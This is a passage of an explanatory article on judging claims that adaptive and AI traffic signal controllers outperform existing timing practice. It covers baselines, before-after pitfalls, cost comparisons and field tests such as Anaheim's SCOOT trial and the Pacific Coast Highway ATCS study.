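# Judging claims that learned controllers beat existing practice: lessons from adaptive traffic signals

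## Traffic signals, their controllers and the claim to be judged

A computer recalculates the timings of adaptive traffic signals from live traffic measurements, whereas an ordinary signal follows settings that an engineer worked out in advance. Cities have used adaptive signals for decades, and some have more recently started controlling their signals with systems that the makers call AI. Reports on both kinds tend to give the percentage by which delay fell after the new system was installed.

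A typical example comes from Chaoyang, a district of Beijing. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes an AI system that has taken over the lights at 62 junctions there since June, and reports that delay at the main junctions fell by at least 15 percent on average and by 30 percent at best. Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026) reports that in a much larger deployment in Shanghai, average speeds rose by 4.1 percent at more than 1,200 junctions, 14.3 percent on 15 key stretches of road and 12 percent across five central areas. Some American figures are higher. U.S. DOT's *Adaptive Signals*, a page listing the technology's benefits, reports weekday travel time savings of "up to 51 percent" from a pilot in the Phoenix area.

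Each of these numbers compares traffic under the new system with the counterfactual, which is what traffic would have been on the same streets, in the same weeks, without it. Anyone with detectors or navigation data can measure traffic under the new system. The counterfactual can't be observed and has to be estimated, so a claim of "30 percent" is only as reliable as that estimate.

### How a signal is timed

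A phase is a set of movements that can go at the same time without conflict, such as both directions of through traffic on the main road. The cycle length is the time the signal takes to run once through all its phases. A phase's split is its share of the cycle, including the green, the yellow and the short all-red pause that clears the junction. When several signals work together, each also has an offset, which is the lag between a shared clock and a fixed point in that signal's cycle, such as the start of the main-road green. These definitions follow the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), a handbook for American signal engineers.

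A main road might have three signals, 375 metres apart, and traffic that moves at 15 metres a second, so that a car needs 25 seconds to get from one signal to the next. All three signals run a 100-second cycle. The main road has a split of 60 seconds, of which 55 are green, and the side streets get the other 40, of which 35 are green. If the offsets are 0, 25 and 50 seconds, a car that leaves the first signal as it turns green reaches each of the others just as it turns green. Every car that passes the first signal during its 55 seconds of green also meets green at the other two. This is a green wave, and its width in seconds is the bandwidth.

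Traffic in the opposite direction does badly. A car that leaves the third signal at the start of its green, at second 50, reaches the middle one at second 75, with five seconds of green left. Only two five-second windows per cycle let a car through all three signals without stopping, a total of 10 seconds compared with 55 in the first direction. A side-street driver who just misses the green waits 65 seconds, even if the main road is empty. The National Academies manual notes that many citizens' complaints about coordination concern this kind of wait, and that a plan designed for the widest possible green wave may increase delay across the network.

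Better timing can cut total delay, but it nearly always shifts some delay from one group of road users to another, which matters when choosing what to measure.

### From the clock to the learned controller

The simplest controller is fixed-time, or pre-timed, which means every interval has a set length regardless of who is there. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) still recommends it for closely spaced downtown junctions with steady traffic, because it makes coordination easy and doesn't rely on detectors, which can break.

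A vehicle-actuated signal detects arriving vehicles, and after a minimum green each one extends the green a little. The phase ends when a long enough gap appears in the traffic, or when the green reaches its maximum while vehicles are waiting for another phase. A fully actuated signal has detectors on every approach and can skip a phase if nobody is waiting for it. A semi-actuated signal has detectors only for the minor movements, and the main road stays green until somebody arrives on the side road. Beijing Daily describes the change in Chaoyang as a move from cars waiting for lights to lights watching cars, which is also true of an ordinary actuated signal without AI.

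On busy roads with signals close together, engineers usually coordinate the signals. They write a handful of time-of-day plans, each with its own cycle length, splits and offsets, and a clock switches between them. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring* gives four as a reasonable minimum for a day: morning peak, evening peak, off-peak day and night. Each switch disrupts coordination while the signals move to the new plan. Engineers calculate the plans from traffic counts, so the plans become outdated as traffic changes. Side streets on such a road may still be actuated, so a coordinated system can also respond to traffic.

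Adaptive control recalculates some or all of these settings from live data. A National Academies synthesis of ten such systems shows how differently they go about it:

- SCOOT, developed in Britain, has detectors well upstream of the junction and a traffic model that estimates the queues. It searches for better timings, but only close to the present ones, so that the signals never lurch.
- SCATS, from Sydney, has no traffic model and does no formal optimisation. Rules turn what the detectors at the stop line measured into timings for the next cycle.
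- OPAC and RHODES, which came out of an American federal research programme in the 1990s, predict arrivals over a short horizon and search for the best timings in the time available. RHODES does this second by second and has no fixed cycle length at all.

The evidence doesn't support ranking each type in this sequence above the one before. The same National Academies synthesis found no hard evidence that systems which anticipate traffic do better than systems which react to it, or that faster adjustment always beats slower. FHWA cites experiments suggesting that well-chosen cycle lengths, changed at set times of day, could outperform a typical adaptive strategy that keeps making small changes to the cycle length to suit the most congested junction. The National Academies manual advises engineers to consider adaptive systems only after fully considering what traditional ones can do, which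 it describes as more than adequate for most locations.

Learned controllers get their decision rule from data or from trial and error. Most research on them uses reinforcement learning, in which the designer specifies the state (what the controller can observe, such as the queue on each approach and the current phase), the actions it can take, the reward, and an environment that determines how traffic moves after each action. *VissimRL* (2026), a software framework for such experiments, notes that the action is typically either to switch phase or to change a phase's length. A simple reward is minus the number of vehicles waiting.

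One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward that follows from action a in state s, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate for "stay green" was −100, twelve cars are now waiting (r = −12), and the best action in the new state has an estimate of −80. With γ at 0.95, the bracket equals (−12 − 76) − (−100) = 12. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises to −98.8, because staying green turned out slightly less bad than expected. After many such updates, the controller takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. In practice, a neural network stores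 the estimates because there are far too many states for a table.

A controller makes many bad decisions while it learns, and real drivers would have to sit through them, so it is trained in a simulator. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers as usually performing well in simulation but often failing after deployment, and calls this the Sim-to-Real gap. For signals, a plainer name is the simulation-to-field gap, the difference between a controller's performance in the simulator and on the street.

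Readers can't tell from the word "AI" in a press report which of these types a city has bought. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a Haidian district system whose large model analyses flows and queues, generates about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds, and lengthens a green by 1 to 15 seconds when a junction clogs. This could be a learned controller or a learned traffic model feeding a conventional search.

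Most adaptive systems with a long record on real streets do not learn. Engineers wrote the rules of SCATS and the objective that SCOOT optimises. Their record is still relevant to learned controllers because the problem of measurement is the same. A city that installs either kind replaces the same sort of timings, relies on detectors with the same faults, and is tempted to make the same quick comparison of last spring with this autumn. We can't use the record to predict how large the gain from a learned controller will be, and a learned controller may well perform better. Even for the older systems, the evidence is incomplete. Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018), in *Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report*, reviewed two decades of federal support for adaptive control and judged the data on time and congestion saved too limited for definitive conclusions.

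### Incumbent, baseline and counterfactual

The incumbent is whatever does the job now. At a traffic signal, it is usually a set of time-of-day plans, but it can be a person. An officer in Shanghai told Xinhua that most of the force used to spend the morning peak at bottlenecks, adjusting the lights by hand.

The baseline is the version of the incumbent that the new system is compared with, and it can differ from the incumbent itself. An evaluator may compare an AI controller with the city's current ten-year-old timings, or with the same timings after an engineer has updated them. In a simulator, the baseline may be a fixed-time plan that no city would run.

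A before-after study measures the same sites before and after a change, and treats the "before" figure as what would have happened without the change. It is a cheap and natural way to judge a change. FHWA recommends timed drives along a route, with delay studies at selected junctions, as the baseline for judging later changes in timing.

In an invented example, average delay at a junction fell from 60 seconds in spring to 42 seconds in summer, after the AI system arrived. That is the 30 percent reduction. But if delay would have dropped to 50 seconds anyway, because schools closed and roadworks finished, the system saved 8 seconds, or 16 percent. If new time-of-day plans would have brought delay down to 45 seconds, the system's gain over those plans is 3 seconds, or about 7 percent. All three percentages are calculated correctly, but the first does not measure the system's effect. The second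 compares the system with leaving the signals alone, and the third compares it with something else the city could have done.

### Four things that can pass for an effect

A weak baseline is perhaps the easiest flaw to overlook, since every measurement in the study may be accurate. Gordon and Tighe (2005) observe in their *Traffic Control Systems Handbook* that the effectiveness of a signal project depends largely on the control method already in use. Even FHWA's *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, a page written to promote adaptive systems, reports that travel time improves by more than 10 percent on average, but by 50 percent or more where the old timing is particularly outdated.

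Simulations show the effect of the baseline more exactly, because they can compare one controller with several baselines in the same traffic. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller at a single junction cut delay by 46.3 percent relative to fixed-time control and by 34.4 percent relative to actuated control. If the fixed-time delay is set to 100, the delay is 53.7 under the learned controller and about 82 under actuated control, so ordinary detectors would have delivered about 18 of the 46 points. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) uses a harder baseline, an actuated signal with optimised settings, and reports reductions of 11 to 32 percent depending on the movement. The Haidian article, by contrast, describes traditional lights as having one timing that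 stays the same 24 hours a day. In the United States, at least, most pre-timed signals have several plans for different parts of the day, according to FHWA.

Other things also change between "before" and "after". In Shanghai, the newer version of the system recommends changes to lanes as well as signal timings, and officers who no longer mind the lights now enforce traffic rules on the street. Either could raise speeds. Both may fairly count as benefits of the whole programme, but not of AI signal timing. A simple before-after comparison can also understate the gain. It probably does so around one Shanghai hospital, if Xinhua is right that average speed there rose 13.2 percent while traffic grew 14.9 percent.

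That hospital junction was a known bottleneck. Cities tend to put new controllers where traffic has lately been at its worst, and such places tend to improve somewhat without any help (regression to the mean). Choosing which results to publish can also make a controller look better. In Haidian the system runs at 19 junctions, but the published gains, about 21 percent in speed and 19 percent on a congestion index, cover 13 of them. An "up to" figure comes from the best site or hour by definition.

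Finally, the measure may leave out the people who were made worse off. For example, a controller at the three signals described earlier might take green time from the side streets. Each hour, 1,000 main-road drivers would see their delay fall from 20 seconds to 14, a 30 percent reduction, while 400 side-street drivers would each wait 15 seconds longer. The main-road drivers would save a total of 6,000 seconds an hour, and the side-street drivers would lose the same amount. A study that timed only cars along the main road would report the 30 percent reduction but leave out the side-street drivers and anyone waiting to cross on foot.

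## What field tests of adaptive signals have found

FHWA's claim of a 10 percent gain, or 50 percent over badly outdated timings, comes from Every Day Counts, a campaign to spread innovations among American road agencies. *Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*, a leaflet from the campaign, warns that the gain might be less dramatic where traffic is stable and predictable, where somebody regularly checks how the signals perform, and where the timings are well maintained. The leaflet also ties the 50 percent to saturated conditions, in which more cars arrive than the green can serve. The campaign's web page, *Adaptive Signal Control*, gives both percentages but omits the warning. An engineer who read only the web page could easily expect a 10 percent gain on a road she had retimed the year before.

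The leaflet refers to "many studies" without naming them. The nearest thing to a check is the 2018 evaluation of FHWA's adaptive-signal programme by Radin and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a research centre within the US Department of Transportation. They collected before-and-after results for adaptive systems and sorted them into three periods matching the programme's phases. The table below gives the median percentage reduction in travel time, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. A minus sign means trips became slower. ACS Lite is a system FHWA had developed in the 2000s, and the four names below it are commercial products.

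| System | 1992–2001 | 2002–2008 | 2009–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPAC | −10 (−18 to −4) | 8 (−10 to 26) | no data |
| RHODES | 1 (−4 to 14) | 6 (−4 to 10) | no data |
| SCOOT | −3 (−15 to 10) | 7 (−15 to 29) | no data |
| SCATS | 19 (7 to 32) | 12 (0 to 21) | 11 (2 to 17) |
| ACS Lite | no data | 5 (−7 to 12) | 19 (6 to 32) |
| SynchroGreen | no data | 23 (14 to 31) | 32 (30 to 34) |
| InSync | no data | no data | 23 (−1 to 46) |
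| QuicTrac | no data | no data | 13 (6 to 19) |
| Surtrac | no data | no data | 25 (24 to 26) |
| All systems | −1 (−18 to 32) | 9 (−15 to 31) | 19 (−1 to 46) |

Only the results from the last period clearly support "more than 10 percent on average", and no travel-time result in any period reaches 50 percent. Some delay results do, with a high of 89 percent. The median results for delay, by period, are −5, 17 and 29 percent. The percentages for delay and travel time differ partly because delay is only part of a trip. If a driver spends one minute of a five-minute trip waiting at lights, saving 30 seconds cuts travel time by 10 percent and delay by 50 percent.

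### How few tests there are

Radin and colleagues describe the number of performance evaluations as relatively small, but they don't give the number of results behind each figure. Some of the medians may come from only two results. In the last period, five of the six travel-time medians lie halfway between the lowest and highest results, allowing for rounding, as the median of two numbers always does. Larger samples could produce this by coincidence, but probably not five times out of six. The 19 percent median for SCATS in the first period, by far the best in that column, fits the same pattern.

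A "result" may also cover only part of a test. Before 2002, the systems that FHWA had funded were installed only in its own pilots, and the only OPAC pilot was in Reston, Virginia, so OPAC's range of −18 to −4 presumably describes different routes or hours at one site. In one InSync comparison, the number of stops fell by 100 percent. Test cars on a main road can sometimes get through without stopping, but a signalised junction with traffic on both roads has to stop some drivers, so this figure can't describe all of them.

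The estimate of the money saved rests on even less evidence. For RHODES, the evaluators had one figure, $1.44 million a year in Pinellas County, Florida. They multiplied it by 53, their count of installations that FHWA's work had influenced, to get an upper estimate of $76 million a year. Only four of the installations they list used RHODES. For the lower estimate, $25 million, they applied the average from three ACS Lite sites to all 53. Their count also never falls from one year to the next, although several sites had switched their systems off by then, so it probably includes systems that no longer ran. Their verdict that the data were too limited seems right. It should carry more weight than their remark elsewhere that the technologies improved travel time, stops and delay "in all cases", which the lowest results in their own tables contradict.

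### Why the later figures are higher

Much of the overall rise reflects a change in which systems have results. OPAC, RHODES and SCOOT have no figures in the last column, while the newcomers InSync and Surtrac have medians of 23 and 25 percent. The systems may also have improved, which is the explanation Radin and colleagues favour. OPAC, RHODES and SCOOT all did better in 2002–2008 than before. But SCATS, the only system with results in all three periods, fell from 19 percent to 12 and then to 11. ACS Lite rose from 5 percent to 19 in a period when FHWA paid for no further development of it, and the 19 probably comes from two results. InSync and Surtrac may well be better systems, but the table can't settle that, because it compares each system with whatever timings its own sites had before.

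The rise may partly reflect worse baseline timings in later years. In Seattle, evaluators compared RHODES with optimised timing plans and considered it an achievement that RHODES nearly matched them. The figures for 2002–2008 instead measure improvement over each site's original time-of-day plans, whatever state those were in. But some early tests also used old timings. When Anaheim, California, tested SCOOT in 1997, its timing plans were about seven years old. Without knowing the age of the timings at the later sites, we cannot tell how much of the rise comes from weaker baselines.

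The change in who evaluated the systems is easier to document. FHWA hired outside evaluators for the pilots in Reston and Seattle. In the middle period, one consultancy, Sabra, Wang & Associates, evaluated all four pilots of ACS Lite for FHWA, which had commissioned the system. A 2008 paper on the system's performance listed Sabra as an author alongside people who had presented the project four years earlier.

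Radin and colleagues say the list of studies for the last period is in an appendix, but it isn't there. Their table of annual money benefits gives sources, and five of its entries are for InSync. Rhythm Engineering, which makes InSync, wrote the sources for two of these, on Salinas, California, and Wichita, Kansas. A third source, credited to Pennsylvania's transportation department, is a case study on the company's website. The transportation departments of Missouri and Colorado published the other two.

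A maker's study can be accurate, but a maker can also leave a poor result unpublished. Evaluations of all four early pilots came out between 1999 and 2003, including the one from Reston, where OPAC made trips longer. Radin and colleagues count 157 new installations for 2009–2015, and the results in the last column can cover only a small share of them. Selective reporting could therefore have affected the results far more in the last period than in the first. The technology may have improved, but the rise from −1 to 19 percent can't be taken as a measure of that improvement.

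A pooled analysis could get further than a table of medians. A median gives every result the same weight, whether it comes from a month of detector data or from a few drives. A pooled analysis weights each result by its precision:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

Here yᵢ is the gain that study i found and sᵢ is its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Suppose one study finds a gain of 20 percent with a standard error of 10 points, and another finds 2 percent with a standard error of 2 points. The median gain is 11 percent. The weights are 0.01 and 0.25, so the pooled effect is (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.26, or about 2.7 percent. Pooling requires evaluators to publish standard errors as well as percentages, and it corrects only for chance. If makers publish results only from their best sites, the pooled effect is a precise estimate of the gain at those sites only.

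### The pilots and what became of them

The federal programme behind OPAC and RHODES, called RT-TRACS, began organising its field tests in 1996. It tried OPAC in Reston, RHODES in Seattle and Tucson, and another new system, RTACL, in Chicago. According to Radin and colleagues, FHWA and the developers chose places where they had contacts and which they could reach easily. The University of Arizona developed RHODES in Tucson, and Reston is close to FHWA's research centre. These locations made the trials easier to supervise, but there was no particular reason to think that adaptive control would help most on these roads.

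OPAC increased travel time and delay in most comparisons, and its evaluators blamed its choice of cycle lengths and splits as well as poor coordination between signals. RHODES had mixed results. RTACL did badly enough that the recommendation was to develop it further before installing it again. Some evaluations also measured performance poorly, because the team only drove up and down the main street a few times, at one time of day. Radin and colleagues note that this could have contributed to the negative results, but so few drives could just as easily have made a system look better than it was.

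All four sites eventually switched their systems off. The staff found them too complex to maintain, and the detectors needed upgrading. The price would have put off other cities as well. An adaptive system cost about $100,000 per junction on top of the ordinary equipment, while retiming a junction by hand cost $2,500 to $3,500. The same money would have paid for at least 28 retimings, enough for more than 80 years at one every three years, the shorter of the usual intervals in FHWA's leaflet.

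FHWA responded with ACS Lite, which was cheaper and worked with ordinary American controllers. Its four pilots had shorter delays and fewer stops, but at least two of the four sites didn't keep it. One was Gahanna, Ohio, where the staff had been interested and cooperative. The city didn't have enough people to maintain the system and didn't think the benefits justified paying for more staff or training. The Gahanna test also showed that the system often made traffic worse if one communication link failed.

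Cities can switch off a system that works, so these decisions don't prove the measured gains were false. But gains measured in a short trial, with FHWA staff on hand, may not last once the city runs the system alone.

In a 2015 survey by Radin and colleagues, 66 percent of agencies that had adopted adaptive signals were satisfied with them and 10 percent were dissatisfied. Still, 22 percent said their system had not demonstrated sufficient benefits. Only about one in six of the agencies surveyed replied, and the evaluators warn that the more interested ones may have been more likely to reply. Satisfaction is also weak evidence of shorter trips, because 55 percent of adopters wanted FHWA's help in validating their system's performance.

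### SCOOT in Anaheim

*Evaluation of the Anaheim Advanced Traffic Control System Field Operational Test* (Moore, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 1999) reports the work of a team from three Californian universities, who recorded what went wrong as well as what they measured. Siemens installed SCOOT near an arena and a stadium, alongside the city's existing system, so that the city could run either. SCOOT normally has its detectors at the far end of each block, just after the previous junction, but Anaheim's were in the middle of the block. Nobody had installed SCOOT on existing detectors before, and the project was meant to show whether it could work with them.

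In October and November 1997, the team took measurements on five evenings under the old system and five under SCOOT, some of them with events at the arena. At each junction they studied, four people, one per approach, counted the standing cars every 15 seconds. Each car counted adds 15 vehicle-seconds of delay, so counts of 6, 8, 3 and 0 in one minute give 17 × 15 = 255 vehicle-seconds. Crews of two also timed their drives along set routes, trying to pass as many cars as passed them so that they moved at the speed of the traffic. Another crew drove a route outside the SCOOT area, where the old system still ran the signals, to detect changes in traffic unrelated to SCOOT.

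Delay at the junctions rose under SCOOT more often than it fell. Increases rarely exceeded 10 percent, and reductions were normally below 5 percent. The team found insufficient evidence that SCOOT was significantly better or worse than the old system at peak times. Travel times fell by up to 10 percent on some routes and rose by up to 15 percent on others.

Two junctions did much worse than the rest, for reasons specific to the project. At the crossing of two busy roads, delay mostly fell by 4 to 8 percent on three approaches but rose by as much as 60 percent on the fourth, probably because of poor settings. The other junction was very quiet, and the project included it only because event traffic passes through it. SCOOT forced it to run the same cycle length as its neighbours, and delays there were very high. SCOOT did best at two junctions with heavy traffic after events, where it kept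 delay substantially lower than the old system did as crowds left.

Communication errors built up at six junctions until SCOOT stopped controlling them and their signals ran on their own. The team discovered this only when a graduate student compared the times at which SCOOT showed a green light with video of the street. For the first three days, SCOOT also stopped at 7:30 in the evening because of a setting that nobody had told the team about. The team lost about half of its junction data to problems like these.

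Moore and colleagues attribute the lukewarm result to the detectors, to the short time for fine-tuning, and to a baseline system that they considered state of the art in the United States, although its plans were seven years old. They have some evidence on the detectors, because SCOOT's estimates of traffic flow in Anaheim had a correlation of 0.86 with counts from video, compared with 0.93 and later 0.96 in Leicester, England. For delay, the correlation in Anaheim was only 0.65. But nobody tested SCOOT in Anaheim with standard detectors, so we don't know how much better it would have done.

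The lost data also changed what the test measured. The team discarded the hours when junctions had dropped out of SCOOT's control, so it estimated how SCOOT performs while connected. That is useful to know, but a city considering buying SCOOT also needs to know how often the connection fails and what happens to traffic when it does.

### Two attempts in Omaha

Researchers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln tested SPOT, an adaptive system from the signal company Peek, on a road in Omaha, Nebraska, where traffic changes suddenly and unpredictably. FHWA's own leaflet recommends adaptive control for this kind of road, but its summary of the 1999 study reports that travel time, delay and stops all increased. The study was a before-after comparison, so something other than SPOT may have contributed.

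Two decades later, Omaha installed another adaptive system. Iowa State University reports that, in an evaluation that ran from 2019 to 2021, the first stage did not improve performance on Dodge Street, the main road in the study, which led to a second stage. In the second stage, travel time on Dodge Street rose by up to 19.1 percent compared with the period before the project, from 4.8 to 5.72 minutes (US Department of Transportation, 2023).

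Travel time then fell to 4.92 minutes during the pandemic lockdown. The department presented this as a success in its summary because the system had shortened its cycles as traffic declined. The system may have responded correctly, but traffic moves faster on emptier roads under almost any signal timing, so the drop isn't evidence that the system helped. If the figures refer to the same stretch and time of day, trips during the lockdown still took slightly longer than trips in normal traffic before the project. Eastbound trips in the evening peak took up to 13 percent less time during the lockdown than before the project, but the lighter traffic could account for the whole difference.

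### Where adaptive control tends to help

Adaptive control has the least to gain on roads that already have good timings. In Seattle, RHODES came close to matching the optimised plans but fell short. FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* reports no clear difference in test cars' average travel times between adaptive and coordinated operation on Power Road in Mesa, Arizona. An agency with old timings can expect a larger gain, but it could get some of that gain by paying a few thousand dollars per junction for new plans.

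Adaptive control is more promising where traffic surges suddenly. Signals timed by the clock can't adjust to when a concert ends, and the clearest gains in Anaheim came when crowds left an event. But SPOT also failed on a road with sudden surges. Surges are therefore a reason to try adaptive control, but they don't guarantee that it will work.

The evidence on heavy congestion conflicts. FHWA's leaflet links the largest gains to saturated roads. Moore and colleagues explain how this could happen in theory. If SCOOT delays congestion for long enough, a short overload can pass before queues build up. But in their measurements of junction delay, SCOOT generally did better off-peak than at the peak. When every approach has more cars than its green time can serve, a controller can give one approach more green only by taking it from another, so it can do little to reduce delay.

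An adaptive system needs working detectors and communications in any traffic, and someone with the time to adjust the settings and clear faults. In the 2015 survey, 32 percent of adopters complained that their system required too much extra detection or communications equipment. One state engineer told Radin and colleagues that four months of full-time work would probably be enough to learn the system, but that there weren't four months to spare.

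## Choosing the baseline

An evaluator can compare an adaptive system with at least four versions of existing practice, and the system may beat one and lose to another.

- Practice as found is whatever ran the signals on the day before installation, including plans that nobody has revised for years and detectors that have stopped working. FHWA's 50 percent gain over badly outdated timings is a comparison of this kind.
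- The retuned incumbent is the same type of control after an engineer has counted the traffic, calculated new plans and corrected them on the street.
- The best affordable alternative is the most useful other thing the agency could do with the same money and staff.
- A simple rule is a formula that picks the next green from live measurements and needs no training. It matters mostly for learned controllers.

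The best affordable alternative is often to monitor signals and retime the worst performers first. Many American states now run software that logs what the detectors and lights do and shows engineers which junctions perform badly. According to the National Academies, Georgia's transportation department uses such software on nearly all of its 4,000 signals, and Minnesota's on nearly all of its 1,400. North Carolina and Maryland each cover more than 1,000 signals with versions that use crowdsourced travel data.

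### Splitting the gain

Suppose the average delay at a junction is 100 seconds under an old signal plan, and retiming the signal would cut it to 88. The city instead installs an adaptive system, measures an average delay of 85 seconds, and correctly reports a 15 percent reduction. But retiming alone would have achieved 12 of those 15 percentage points. Compared with the retimed plan, the adaptive system saves 3 seconds out of 88, or 3.4 percent.

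Retiming could plausibly account for twelve points. Researchers at Auburn University calculated new timings for an arterial whose cycle was too long and whose signals were poorly coordinated. They reported a 20 percent reduction in average delay for through traffic without adaptive control, although this figure may come from their traffic model rather than from measurements on the street.

The headline figure can also include the effect of new equipment. The crew that installs an adaptive system may also add detectors or repair old ones, which would help ordinary actuated signals as well. If the retimed plan with the same repairs would have brought delay down to 86 seconds, the adaptive system's contribution is 1 second, or 1.2 percent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *After presence detection, adaptive signal control, and transit signal priority were implemented* (2011) reports that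 total travel time fell by 22 percent and delay by 40 percent on an eight-mile corridor between Marietta and Atlanta, Georgia, after new detection, SCATS and bus priority were introduced together. We can't determine from those two figures how much of the improvement came from SCATS.

The split matters because retiming is much cheaper than adaptive control. Historically, an adaptive system cost about $100,000 per junction and a retiming cost $2,500 to $3,500. At those prices, an agency that retimed the example junction every three years for twelve years would pay about $12,000 to cut average delay by 12 seconds, or $1,000 per second. The adaptive system would save 3 more seconds for an extra $88,000, or about $29,000 per second, excluding maintenance.

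Some later systems were cheaper. In Colorado, they cost $20,300 to $82,300 per junction, depending on the upgrades required, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive signal control can be installed for $20,300 to $82,300 per intersection* (2014). The department's *Overall Cost to Implement Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Florida* (2021) gives a range of $30,000 to $96,400. AI has not obviously lowered the price. *The Capital Cost of an AI-Driven Adaptive Signal Control* (2026), also from the department, reports a vendor's estimate of $115,810 per junction, plus $10,050 a year to run it, for an AI-driven system in Maricopa County, Arizona. At the historical prices, one year's running costs would pay for about three retimings.

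### The Pacific Coast Highway test

Campbell and Skabardonis (2014), in *Field Testing the Effectiveness of Adaptive Traffic Control for Arterial Signal Management*, took unusual care with the baseline. They chose five miles of coast road in Los Angeles where all nine signals already ran under ATCS, the city's adaptive system. They measured travel times under ATCS in March and early April 2013. Then they switched ATCS off and ran two sets of optimised time-of-day plans, one from mid-May to early June and the other in the second half of June.

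The two sets of plans differed in cycle length. Caltrans, the state transportation department, had held ATCS to a 230-second cycle during peak periods in 2012 and a 240-second cycle during the test, so ATCS could adjust only splits and offsets at those times. One set of plans kept a 230-second cycle during peak periods to make the comparison fair. The other used the cycle lengths that the timing software selected, typically 170 seconds.

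The researchers had optimised the plans in software and tried them in a simulator, but still had to correct them on the street. Some offsets were several seconds too long. At one junction, the controller ignored its maximum green and gave a side street 15 seconds per cycle that should have gone to the main road.

Bluetooth readers along the road recorded travel times. The table shows how Campbell and Skabardonis ranked the three strategies, with 1 for the shortest travel time. An asterisk marks the differences they listed as statistically significant.

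| Direction and period | ATCS | 230-second plans | Short-cycle plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound, morning peak | 1* | 3 | 2 |
| Southbound, midday | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Southbound, evening peak | 2 | 1 | 3* |
| Northbound, morning peak | 2 | 3* | 1 |
| Northbound, midday | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Northbound, evening peak | 2 | 1 | 3* |

ATCS was clearly faster in the southbound morning peak, when most drivers head towards Santa Monica. Trips took about 8 minutes, 2.9 minutes less than under the 230-second plans, and the difference was significant for most of the peak. A well-designed adaptive system can therefore beat freshly optimised plans on a real road. Northbound in the morning, ATCS was 1 minute faster than the 230-second plans, but the difference was significant only between 8 and 9 o'clock. ATCS was about as fast as the short-cycle plans in that direction.

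In the evening peak, when the heavy traffic goes north, northbound trips took 16.75 minutes under ATCS, 14.33 under the 230-second plans, and almost 20 under the short-cycle plans. Both sets of fixed plans were optimised, yet ATCS was about 17 percent slower than the 230-second plans and about 16 percent faster than the short-cycle plans. Travel times varied so much that the 2.4-minute difference between ATCS and the 230-second plans was not statistically significant. The difference of about 5.5 minutes between the two sets of fixed plans was significant, especially at the start and end of the peak.

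ATCS ranked first in only one of the six comparisons, while the 230-second plans ranked first in four. According to the abstract, ATCS performed better than the fixed-time plans in the peak direction, but this was true only in the morning, and ATCS came second in the evening.

The midday rankings mean little. Both timing sets used the same 180-second plan at midday, yet one ranks above the other in both directions. Northbound midday trips took roughly 0.4 minutes longer in the second half of June than a few weeks earlier, under the same plan. ATCS was also about 0.4 minutes slower than the 230-second set northbound at midday, so that difference could easily be due to chance or a change in traffic.

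The poor evening result for the short-cycle plans is less certain than the significance test suggests. By June, communication faults had made the traffic counts at the four southernmost junctions unreliable, and northbound drivers pass those junctions first. If beach traffic was heavier in late June, it could account for part of the 5.5 minutes. Campbell and Skabardonis had usable counts for ATCS and the 230-second plans, and found no significant difference in peak traffic between the two.

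When the road was overloaded, ATCS gave the side street too much green at Sunset Boulevard, the main evening bottleneck. The side street got an average of 30 seconds per cycle while 100 or more cars queued on the main road. The 230-second plan capped that green at 24 seconds, and the side-street detectors showed no increase in queueing, so ATCS had been wasting at least 5 seconds per cycle. This was probably because the main road widens from two lanes to five just before the junction. Gaps open up between the departing cars, and the detector readings then look as if the queue has cleared.

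Once the queue at Sunset had formed, ATCS lengthened the main road's green at the first major junction before the bottleneck from 163 to 170 seconds. The longer green only brought more cars to the back of the queue. Beyond the bottleneck, 57 percent of the time it chose offsets that stopped many of the departing cars at each of the next three signals. The offsets in the fixed plans shortened trips by 2.4 percent in both directions.

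These errors probably explain only a small part of the evening result. Better green times and offsets at Sunset might have helped, but most of the lost time was elsewhere. About 2.3 minutes of ATCS's deficit came on the first stretch, around California Incline and Chautauqua Boulevard, before northbound drivers reach Sunset.

### SCATS and ACS Lite against tuned plans

In 2005, Cobb County, Georgia, installed SCATS at 15 junctions that already had optimised time-of-day plans. For *A Probe-Vehicle-Based Evaluation of Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Hunter, Wu and colleagues (2012) drove test cars with GPS along the roads before and after the change, in weekday peaks, at quieter times and at weekends. Neither system was clearly better, except on Cumberland Parkway, where SCATS always matched or beat the old plans. Radin and colleagues collected SCATS results with median travel time reductions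 of 11 to 19 percent, but the earlier timings at those sites may have been much worse than Cobb County's.

ACS Lite reduced delay in all four of its pilots but did worse against a good baseline. *Evaluation of Actuated, Coordinated, and Adaptive Signal Control Systems* (Chia, Wu and colleagues, 2017) compared it with finely tuned time-of-day coordination and with uncoordinated actuated signals on two congested roads around Disneyland in Anaheim. The tuned plans beat ACS Lite, particularly at peak times, when traffic was heavy but predictable. ACS Lite was better suited to light, variable traffic.

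It is unclear whether this test took place on real streets. The abstract describes a test "along two congested arterials", and one of the authors worked at a traffic management centre, which both suggest that it did. But the abstract doesn't mention how the team measured traffic, and the reference list includes two traffic simulators, CORSIM and Vissim. The study is good evidence that the baseline matters, but it shouldn't count as a field result until someone confirms that the test was run on real streets.

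### Max-pressure, a simple rule

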